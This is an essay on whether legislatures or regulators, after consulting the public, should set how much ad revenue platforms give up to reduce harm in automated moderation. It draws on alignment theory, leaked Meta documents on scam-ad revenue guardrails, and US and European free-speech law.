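# Setting the trade-off between advertising revenue and online harm in automated content moderation by democratic means

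## What is being traded, and the case for a public decision

In automated content moderation, software makes most of the decisions about which posts and advertisements an online platform removes, shows to fewer people, labels or leaves alone. The software and the people behind it make up a moderation system. Many large platforms are free to use and earn their money from advertising, so moderation costs them revenue. A blocked ad earns nothing, and a post that holds people's attention helps to earn money whether or not it does harm. Someone has to decide how much revenue is worth giving up to spare people a given amount of harm. The company usually decides this now, but a public authority, meaning a legislature or a regulator acting under powers a legislature gave it, could decide instead after asking the public.

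### How the platform earns its money

An ad-funded platform sells its users' attention. Each time an ad space comes up on someone's screen, software auctions it. Instagram computes a "total value score" for each ad from the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (roughly, how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants) and a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total gets the space, so the highest bid does not always win.

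The estimated rate matters because advertisers on Facebook can choose to pay for showings of the ad, clicks, or other actions, and a large bid for a click is worth little if a click is unlikely. Google's *Auction model*, which describes a tool for publishers rather than a social feed, gives an example. A $5 bid with a 50% chance of a billable showing has an expected value of $2.50 before Google's share, so it beats a $10 bid with a 10% chance, which is worth $1.

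The posts between the ads keep people scrolling, and more scrolling creates more ad slots to auction. On Facebook, a set of machine-learning models selects and ranks those posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Such models need an objective, a quantity their builders want them to maximize or minimize. Engagement (clicks, comments, time spent) is a common objective for feeds, though some services also use surveys of user satisfaction.

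### One post and one ad

Suppose a user posts a video promising guaranteed returns on a new cryptocurrency. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote after two years of talks with six services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble, describes what typically happens next. Software first compares the upload with databases of material already known to break the rules, and blocks any match. This video is new, so it goes live within seconds. A classifier, a model trained to recognise rule-breaking, then gives it a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that it breaks a rule.

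The outcome depends on thresholds, the scores at or above which the system acts. Suppose the platform removes items automatically at 0.95 and sends them to a human moderator at 0.6 (both figures are invented). If the video scores 0.97, the system removes it, perhaps before anyone has watched it. If it scores 0.7, it often stays visible while it waits for review, though the platform may demote it, showing it lower in people's feeds or in fewer of them. If it scores 0.3, nothing happens unless somebody reports it. If a moderator takes the video down, the user can normally appeal.

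Providers also have to decide which posts moderators review first. Ofcom imagines two items waiting for review: a post that is almost certainly vicious hate speech, with 100 views an hour, and a milder and more doubtful one with 10,000 views an hour and rising. Whichever the moderators take first, people keep seeing the other while it waits, with whatever harm that causes. Nor can a service demote everything a classifier flags as slightly suspicious, because that would include many harmless posts, some of which users want to see. Providers make these choices "implicitly or explicitly", in Ofcom's phrase, when they configure their systems.

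Ofcom's account covers posts. An ad for the same cryptocurrency can be scored and checked against a threshold in the same way, but it comes with a bid. The platform can refuse the ad, let it run, or do something close to demotion by handicapping it in the auction, for instance with a lower quality score. If the platform refuses the ad, the runner-up takes the space, so the revenue at stake is only the difference between what the two would have paid.

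### The rate that nobody states

The exchange rate is the revenue a decision-maker is willing to give up to avoid one unit of measured harm. A moderation system contains such a rate even if the company running it never writes the number down.

Suppose an ad would appear 10,000 times and earn the platform $40 more than its replacement. A crude measure of harm is the number of times people see a fraudulent ad. If the classifier score is the true probability of fraud, an ad scoring 0.95 has 9,500 expected fraudulent views, so blocking it costs the platform about $4.20 per thousand. An ad scoring 0.5 has 5,000, so blocking it costs $8 per thousand. A platform that blocks only ads scoring 0.95 or higher behaves as if it would give up $4.20 to prevent a thousand fraudulent views, but not $8.

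Let *p* be the score, *H* the harm the item does if it is fraudulent, *R* the net revenue from showing it and λ the exchange rate. Blocking is worthwhile when λ × *p* × *H* is at least *R*. The threshold for *p* is therefore *R* / (λ*H*), and anyone who knows *R*, *H* and the threshold can work out λ. In *The Political Economy of AI*, the Oxford economist Kasy (2024) gives the general form of this rule, in which a system acts whenever a predicted outcome reaches a cut-off. He also describes how to work backward for a whole society, from the policies actually chosen to the weights on different people's welfare that would justify them, which show whose interests count.

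Inferring a platform's rate from its threshold can mislead, because the platform may keep the threshold high to avoid blocking honest advertisers. Ofcom treats every provider as facing this trade-off, since a setting that lets fewer bad items through will usually catch more innocent ones. Once the calculation includes the cost of wrongful blocking, the rate implied by a threshold of 0.95 is above $4.20. So a high threshold does not prove that a company cares little about fraud, and an outsider who wants to know its real rate has to find out what else it was trying to protect.

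In the next example, which also uses invented figures, the platform carries a billion ad views a day, with the same $4 of net revenue at stake per thousand views, and lowers the threshold in steps.

| Threshold | Fraudulent views per 10,000 ad views | Revenue given up per day, compared with 0.95 | Honest ad views blocked per day, compared with 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | $0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | $5,000 | 250,000 |
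| 0.4 | 20 | $13,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $33,000 | 5,250,000 |

Each step prevents a million fraudulent views. The first costs $5,000 in revenue, the second $8,000 and the third $20,000. The cost rises because ads caught at lower scores are more often honest. If these are the best results the platform can get, the rows lie on its trade-off curve, the set of best available pairs of revenue and harm, where reducing harm means giving up revenue. Somebody willing to give up $10 to prevent a thousand fraudulent views would stop at 0.4. Ofcom expects much the same pattern when services hire moderators. A service that already reviews its worst and most popular items first gets less from each extra moderator.

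Hardly anyone would object to a better classifier, which improves the whole trade-off curve between advertising revenue and online harm, but people disagree about which point on the curve to choose. Companies sometimes quantify that choice privately, as Meta did with its revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much revenue safety measures may cost.

### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone affected

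The company's figure is unlikely to be the one the public would choose, because the company's decision creates what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. When a person loses savings to a fraudulent ad, the loss does not affect the platform's accounts unless it drives users away, makes advertisers nervous or leads to a fine.

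Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Their example is a developer, Mark, whose recommendation model maximises engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and changes nothing. The system is doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering helps only in the first case, even though the code and the polarisation could be identical in both.

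A socially aligned system can still cause some harm. Korinek and Balwit ask that a system properly account for its externalities, which may well leave some of them in place. In the table above, a threshold low enough to catch every fraud would also block most honest advertisers, and society might sensibly reject it.

Korinek and Balwit's benchmark, "ideal social alignment", assumes that society has complete preferences, so that for any two options it either ranks one above the other or holds them equal. It also assumes that society itself builds, runs and fully controls the system. Society is then the operator, so the social alignment problem reduces to the direct one. A perfectly altruistic company could in theory achieve the same result. But Korinek and Balwit warn that a supposed altruist who misreads what society wants, or fails to notice that it has changed its mind, becomes a dictator.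 The warning applies to any platform that offers to balance safety and revenue on the public's behalf.

Neither assumption holds in practice. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, given a few reasonable-looking conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings that always avoids such cycles is to let one person decide.

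This is less of a problem for a vote on the exchange rate than it may seem. The rate is a single number. If each voter has a favourite rate and likes others less the further they are from it, majority votes between pairs of rates produce no cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins. The problem returns when people must rank several harms at once. For such cases, Korinek and Balwit use a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. A system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts those comparisons. Where there is no such agreement, society may choose to let the operator decide, or the dispute may stay open until some political process resolves it.

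### Who picks the objective

Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, leaves much less room for private discretion than Korinek and Balwit, who allow a good deal. He argues that AI systems maximise a measurable objective and that people disagree about what it should be, so automated decisions create winners and losers. Most public anger about AI concerns systems that did what their owners intended, so the conflict is between people over who chooses the objective. At present, that choice belongs to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires. Kasy wants the people affected by the decisions to share control of these resources.

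Kasy does not expect markets or privacy rights to solve the problem. A model learns patterns across many people, so one person who withholds their data barely changes how the model treats them or anyone else. Leaving a platform is hard while everyone else stays, and he argues that companies deliberately keep it hard by preventing users of one network from reaching those on another. He is also sceptical of appeals to corporate conscience, reasoning in the earlier paper that if companies mainly maximise profit, their ethics will be cosmetic or will serve profit.

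He also thinks the public can make this decision. People may not understand how a model works, but they can easily grasp that it maximises a stated quantity, and they can argue about what that quantity should be. He suggests panels drawn by lot, as juries are, or "liquid democracy", in which each person votes on an issue or gives their vote to someone they trust.

A bakery can choose its own objectives without a public vote because customers who dislike its bread can go elsewhere. That check is weak for content moderation, since the advertiser is the paying customer and the person defrauded is not. Most of Kasy's argument would apply to any powerful company, with or without AI. It also supports public decisions about factory smoke, and a moderation system at least has settings that an authority could specify. A harder objection, even for those who accept his diagnosis, is that legislatures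 are themselves open to capture and short of public trust, so moving the choice from a company to a government may only change which narrow interest makes it. Kasy's answer is participation beyond elections, which he offers more as a programme than as a tested design.

*From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of Kasy's book on the same theme, finds two further gaps. The book may underrate technical matters such as explainability, and its focus on predictive AI leaves questions about generative and agentic systems open. Explainability matters more here, because people who vote on an objective need some way to tell whether the system is following it. The other gap matters little for a classifier that scores ads, since that is predictive AI. Kasy concedes a related limit in the 2024 paper: an optimising system leaves out whatever its builders cannot measure, and the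 damage grows as the system gets better at optimising. This problem would remain if the objective were chosen by vote.

The most direct objection to a public decision is that moderation is the platform's own business. Kasy describes the libertarian premise behind this view, that outcomes are just if they arise from private property, contract and voluntary exchange. Korinek and Balwit do not share the premise, but they still count a firm's freedom to design its product as a value in open societies. The objection is strong where users want different things. At the time of Ofcom's report, X allowed consensual adult nudity that other services banned, and people could pick the service that suited them. A single public rule on matters of taste would take that choice away.

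The defence does not fit fraud well. The victim agreed to an exchange only because someone lied about it, and even a strict libertarian has no reason to protect the liar. People agree that fraud is bad about as widely as they agree on anything in politics, although they may disagree about how much revenue to give up to reduce it. The case for a public decision therefore looks strong for fraudulent ads and much weaker for lawful speech that some people find offensive.

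An authority that takes on this decision has six tasks, which it must do in order. It must first settle which harms it may decide about, given the free-speech limits on government, and then what form its decision will take. Next it must turn a guideline such as "protect users from fraud" into a harm measure, and estimate how much revenue each reduction in that measure would cost. It can usefully ask the public for an exchange rate between revenue and harm only once it has done this. Finally, it must enforce the answer, through its own inspectors or perhaps through licensed private regulators like those Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed.

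## How platforms set the balance now

Platforms do not usually publish how much revenue they are willing to give up to reduce harm. Outsiders know about these trade-offs largely from leaked internal documents, the fullest of which concern Meta (called Facebook until 2021). In a few cases, the documents include measurements of both harm and lost business, along with the managers' decision. Journalists chose which passages to quote, and Meta says their selection distorts its record.

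### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, reported that users were more likely to rate posts with a wide reach as bad for the world. Facebook's engineers and data scientists then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate that way, and demoted those posts in the news feed.

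In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each opening a "session", and executives closely watch the number of sessions, which is a proxy for revenue. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in a summary it posted internally in November 2020.

For the second version, the team demoted more posts but pushed each one down less. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but it did not reduce sessions or the time people spent. Facebook approved this version.

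Roose and colleagues do not say how far sessions fell, so their account can't show how much harm Facebook accepted for each session it kept. Facebook chose an option with more harm and no loss of business over one with less harm and fewer sessions. A company that always chose this way would never give up any revenue to reduce harm. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, denied that Facebook works like this, saying that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent".

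The milder version also had the advantage of doing less damage if the measure of harm was wrong. People may call a post bad for the world because it is hateful or false, but perhaps also because it reports a disaster or praises a politician they dislike. A model trained on their answers would demote all of these posts.

Facebook could change the balance quickly when it wanted to. Days after the 2020 American presidential election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to give more weight in the feed to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made outlets such as CNN more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said that Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

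Political risk, as well as revenue, may have influenced these decisions. Two people familiar with the discussions told the reporters that policy executives vetoed a tool to notify users who had interacted with false news, because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this and said the tool had worked less well than hoped. If the two people are right, some of the apparent tolerance of harm came from fear of political backlash.

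A memo from April 2020 is more explicit about the priority of engagement. Two years earlier, Facebook had begun ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article now in the Congressional record, a like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other.

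Zuckerberg presented the new ranking as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook, and they did. According to internal memos, Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments and original posts were declining, and the new ranking slowed the decline. But the ranking also rewarded anger. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

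The ranking gave an extra boost to posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. Early tests on civic and health information showed that weakening the boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

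The quoted passage gives no number for "material", so the team had no way to know how much engagement it could lose. It could reduce harm only in ways that left engagement roughly intact. The position later shifted. In August 2021, after user surveys and public criticism over the January riot at the US Capitol, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

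### Scam ads and the revenue guardrail

Meta's staff could count the money from ads directly. In late 2024 they projected that the company would earn 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods, including those for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Reuters made the projection public in November 2025 in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, which draws on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions had produced since 2021.

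Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that the company had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta would tell other outlets only that fraud brings in less than 10% of revenue.

Staff also made a narrower estimate that covered only "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud. They estimated that Meta showed 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. If both numbers cover the same ads, Meta earned roughly $1.30 per thousand shown, before subtracting what it would have earned from replacement ads.

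Meta bans an advertiser only when its software puts the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Taken alone, that threshold treats one wrongful ban as being as bad as 19 missed fraudsters. Advertisers it suspects of fraud but scores below 95% have to pay more to win an ad auction, a surcharge Meta calls a "penalty bid". Penalty bids reduce the number of scam ads that win, but Meta earns more from each one that does, which offsets part of the lost revenue. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce harm. The surcharge still gives the company a financial reason to keep suspected fraudsters as customers.

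Meta also tolerated more from advertisers who spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large accounts run more ads and so probably collect more mistaken strikes, which may justify part of the gap. Higher revenue alone does not justify it, because an account that earns Meta more usually reaches more people, and so does more harm if it is fraudulent.

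In the first half of 2025, Meta's team that vetted suspect advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. A document from November 2024 put revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, at $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was about 4% of that revenue.

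The two figures come from different periods, so the percentage is only a rough guide. But even if scam revenue had halved between those periods, the limit would have covered less than a tenth of it. The limit also had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake, which left less for blocking scams.

Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. The difference matters because a team can exceed a projection. But the manager in charge wrote to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails," which sounds more like a limit than a projection.

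The guardrail is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own targets. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone equals 2.8% of revenue, nearly 19 times the guardrail. The executives may have expected honest ads to fill most of the freed ad space, or the limit may have been as soft as Stone says. The last cut is only 0.2 points, which suggests that Meta was content to stop near that level, although the remaining scams may also be the hardest to catch.

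Staff also compared this income with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than two months' revenue from higher-risk scam ads. According to the November 2024 document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this is company policy.

Meta's Chinese business shows most clearly what the company could have done. Chinese companies may advertise on Facebook to people abroad, and in 2024 they brought Meta more than $18 billion. About 19% of that came from ads for scams and other banned content, according to a second Reuters investigation. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. The team paused its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, and Meta disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

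Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even so, the team had roughly halved the problem within six months, so Meta's technology could do better than the 16%.

In May 2025 Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads from China in one month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the total. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

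Meta also considered checking the identity of every advertiser. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, and the company decided to do it only where the law required. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of revenue already came from verified advertisers. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that Meta has since set a target of 90% by the end of 2026.

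Taiwan required verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there. In Meta's own tests, verification cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry claims a 96% fall in investment scam ads over a year, but it had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system. Meta's software showed the blocked ads to people in other countries, so part of the reduction was offset there. Staff noted that the harm would shift to those countries too.

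Japan relied on a weaker check. Its officials searched Meta's public Ad Library for scams, so Meta's staff ran the same searches first and deleted the scams they found. In The Pulitzer Prizes' copy of the Reuters report, staff describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone answered that an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. That is true of the ads staff found, but scams that didn't match the search terms could stay up, so the officials' searches would make Facebook seem to have fewer scams than it did.

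Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. But reports depend on people noticing a scam and thinking it worth reporting. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages it received each week, which probably discouraged people from reporting.

According to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, the company also says it took down 159 million scam ads in a year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Removals rise when fraudsters submit more ads, so the count is a poor measure of how many got through.

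The documents have since become evidence in court. The Consumer Federation of America built much of its April 2026 complaint on the Reuters reporting, including the 0.15% limit and the penalty bids, according to *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026). Santa Clara County sued in May over the same guardrails (Reuters, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*). Rhode Island sued in October, alleging that Meta also helped to create the ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

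The European Commission preliminarily found in December that Meta had broken EU law on scam ads, a finding Meta rejects, according to The Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. In one American case, Meta argues that it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). The leaked figures concern fraud that Meta could have removed at a financial cost, even though no moderation system could keep out all misleading content.

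### Pressure from advertisers

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem. It told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. A company that wants to keep advertisers' money has reason to protect them first. Advertisers have also tried to use their influence collectively, through a boycott and a standing alliance.

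In mid-2020, a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit asked companies to stop buying ads on Facebook until it removed racist content. Starbucks and Levi's were among those that did, according to The Drum's *Facebook, YouTube and Twitter advance hate speech talks with brands* (2020). Advertisers also pressed the platforms through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) had founded in 2019. GARM grew from 16 companies to 122 members, including 61 advertisers, the six big agency groups and 11 of the media platforms themselves (GARM, 2022).

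In July 2020, during the boycott, Facebook told advertisers that the industry had settled on four areas for immediate action: definitions of harmful content, measurement, audits and controls over where ads appear. Axios' *Advertising giants agree to evaluate mutual definition of hate speech* (2020) also reported agreement on 11 standard definitions. By September, YouTube and Twitter had joined Facebook in accepting common definitions. The boycott probably sped up the agreement but was not its only cause, because the 15 months of talks had begun well before the boycott.

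These agreements gave advertisers more control over their own ads than over what users saw. Facebook can protect a brand by keeping its ads away from a racist post, but still leave the post up for users to read. GARM's remit was also narrow. According to WFA's *About GARM*, it offered a voluntary framework and took no part in rating content or deciding where members spent their money.

Hill (2025) compares the boycott and the alliance in *Stop hate for profit*, and notes that civil society groups have sometimes seen advertisers as useful allies against extreme content. But she also cites research suggesting that half-hearted industry standards can cost creators their livelihoods and news outlets their income. Creators, news outlets and users have no vote on those standards.

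After Elon Musk bought Twitter, renamed it X and dropped some of its content rules, many advertisers left. In August 2024 X sued the WFA and several of its members, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott. Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* that GARM shut down within days, saying it could not afford to fight the case.

A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2026. She held that X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law exists to prevent, even if it had lost revenue (Mekelburg, *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*). X appealed, then dropped its claims in a settlement that July (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). On the day of the settlement, WFA (2026) announced that it would never restart GARM or form anything similar.

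Meanwhile, the US competition and consumer protection regulator, the FTC, acted against the agencies that buy ads for large brands. It barred Omnicom from withholding ad money from publishers because of their politics, unless an individual client expressly asks it to (FTC, 2025). In April 2026 it accused three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding through GARM and another trade body to impose common "brand safety" standards, which it said had cut off income to publishers of disfavoured political views.

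The three groups accepted orders against such agreements without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Havas settled in July, and the six largest agency groups are now all under similar FTC orders.

An American brand can still move its advertising elsewhere, but its agency can no longer agree on a common standard with rival agencies. Even the largest advertisers have limited influence when they act alone. In July 2024 Meta's two biggest advertisers, the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, were together spending about $17 million a day. At that rate, their spending over a year would be just under 4% of Meta's revenue.

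## Deciding what may be put to a public decision

A majority can reasonably decide how much revenue a platform should give up to prevent fraud but not, in a country with free-speech rights, which party's posts people see. The authority therefore has to sort content before it consults anyone, separating what the law already forbids, what is lawful but harmful, and what government may not restrict. The sorting depends on the country. Germany bans some hateful speech that is legal in the United States, so a German authority that asks how much of it a platform must catch is enforcing the law, while an American authority that asked the same question would be censoring.

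### Where a trade against revenue makes sense

Fraudulent ads are the clearest case. The legislature has already decided that nobody may run them. The open questions are how hard the platform must look for them and how many honest ads it may block by mistake, and people can weigh the consequences of both. Free-speech law is not a major obstacle, since the US Supreme Court held in 1980 that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

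However, the authority should count only the revenue a platform loses by blocking honest ads, plus the cost of checking, because the platform has no fair claim to money from fraudulent ads. Suppose again that blocking an ad with 10,000 views costs the platform $40. If the ad has a 95% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss of honest revenue is $2, or about 21 cents per thousand fraudulent views prevented, compared with $4.20 if all the lost revenue counted. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is $20, or $4 per thousand instead of $8. The honest advertisers' own losses are in addition to these amounts.

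Revenue should have no weight in decisions about images of child sexual abuse, but somebody still has to set the threshold for how closely an upload must match a known image to be flagged. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, offered its customers a tool that compares uploads with a database of known images and let each customer choose the threshold. Accepting looser matches is not always better, because false alarms use up the time of the people who investigate real cases.

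Lawful but harmful content includes sincere but false claims about vaccines and posts that praise extreme dieting. A platform can choose to demote these, but an authority that orders it to do so is treating lawful messages as harms, which American courts rarely allow. An authority has more room to regulate a feature that does harm whatever the message, such as notifications that keep teenagers awake. Fewer notifications probably mean less time on the app and less advertising revenue, so the public can weigh that revenue against teenagers' sleep without judging any post.

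Lawful political speech is the hardest case. A false claim about an election can do more damage than most scams, and a platform might lose little revenue by demoting such claims, so the trade-off could look excellent. But officials would have to say which political claims count as harmful, and they, or the politicians who appoint them, may win or lose office because of those claims.

### What American courts allow

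The leading American case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024), in which NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged laws from Texas and Florida. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. The Florida law's restrictions on moderation included a ban on removing political candidates.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, all nine justices voted to send the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole. Five also joined an opinion that explains how the First Amendment applies to feeds. A platform that uses its own content standards to decide what appears in Facebook's News Feed or on YouTube's homepage is expressing something by its selection, as a newspaper editor does when selecting other people's articles. A state that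 interferes needs at least a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Texas's declared aim was to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms, and the majority held that government cannot restrict speech "to improve or better balance the speech market".

Texas wanted platforms to leave more posts up, whereas an authority trying to reduce harm would usually want fewer. The Court's reasoning applies to both, and an order to remove posts has the further problem of silencing the people who wrote them. The Court could accept an interest in reducing fraud, but probably not an interest in making political debate healthier.

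The majority said that many other kinds of regulation remain possible, and it left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to any content standards. A feed that ranks posts purely by predicted engagement comes close to that description, and it is also the kind in which revenue most directly determines what people see.

Florida tried to use this opening when its case returned to the trial court, arguing that algorithms choose what users see. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) rejects the argument because people write the standards and build algorithms to apply them. The First Amendment therefore covers feeds that mix human judgment with automation. But the judge added that a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged "might well be subject to significant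 regulation" that would be unconstitutional for other platforms, and he sent the case to trial.

A federal judge in California went further in August 2026, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. He refused a request from Meta, Google and TikTok to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, calling such feeds a mirror of users' own interests and not the platforms' speech. The companies have appealed. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, objects that he read *Moody* too narrowly and exploited questions the Supreme Court had set aside.

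In October the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The ban covers platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, regardless of what people post there. "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected," Judge Kevin Newsom wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*. In June the Sixth Circuit had sided with Ohio over a law on minors, and Masnick and Gellis attributed that ruling to moral panic in *netchoice*, their posts for the site Techdirt. *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that NetChoice sued in November to overturn a New York law that bars platforms from delivering certain content to users under 18.

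The states have done best with rules about features and age, but all of these victories concern children, and a court might well reject the same restrictions for adults. For example, an American authority that wanted to reduce the weight a feed gives to predicted comments could argue its case, but it would have no settled precedent to rely on.

Even a rule about fraud could conflict with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from civil liability for what other people post. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 overrides a Texas requirement to monitor and filter content that minors can see, according to *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (Mealey's, 2026). A state that ordered platforms to filter ads might face the same objection, but Congress could avoid it by amending Section 230.

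Courts may also narrow Section 230's protection. Some judges reason that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech, as *Moody* suggests, the statute does not cover it. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, thinks this confuses a constitutional right with a separate protection that Congress chose to give.

Florida also required platforms to apply their standards consistently, with severe penalties for failing to do so. The judge thought this requirement was probably too vague to be constitutional, because people can disagree endlessly about whether two decisions match. Another provision barred platforms from using algorithms to place posts by or about candidates above or below other posts, which no feed can avoid doing. A guideline ordering platforms to "protect users from harmful content", backed by large fines, would also invite a challenge for vagueness.

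### The European test of proportionality

European law is more open to balancing. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as preventing crime or protecting health and other people's rights. Courts test whether a restriction is proportionate. It must serve its aim, restrict expression no more than needed to achieve it, and do enough good to justify the loss of freedom.

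The invented platform with a billion ad views a day shows how the test would apply to a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 prevents a million fraudulent views a day and blocks 250,000 honest ones. That change is suitable and hardly looks excessive. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.1 prevents another million fraudulent views but blocks four million more honest ones, which a court could well find excessive. The court could also find the change unnecessary if checking advertisers' identities would stop as much fraud and block fewer honest businesses.

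Proportionality favours measures short of removal, such as labelling or demoting a post. Douek points out that these measures look like weak enforcement if the only question is whether a post breaks a rule. Under proportionality they can be the right answer, because they reduce the harm and leave the post available.

The two traditions also differ on who should set the limits. *Moody* treats state interference as the main danger. *Regulating Speech Online* (2022) reports that Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, criticised Twitter's January 2021 ban of Donald Trump and suggested a law like Germany's NetzDG. That law made large platforms liable if they failed to remove illegal posts promptly.

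Such a deadline also sets an error rate, though legislators rarely describe it that way. A platform gains almost nothing from any single post and risks a fine for leaving it up, so it deletes when in doubt. Douek argues that such laws rest on the false assumption that platforms could remove the bad posts, and only the bad ones, if they tried harder. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act put more weight on how a platform manages risk across its whole system.

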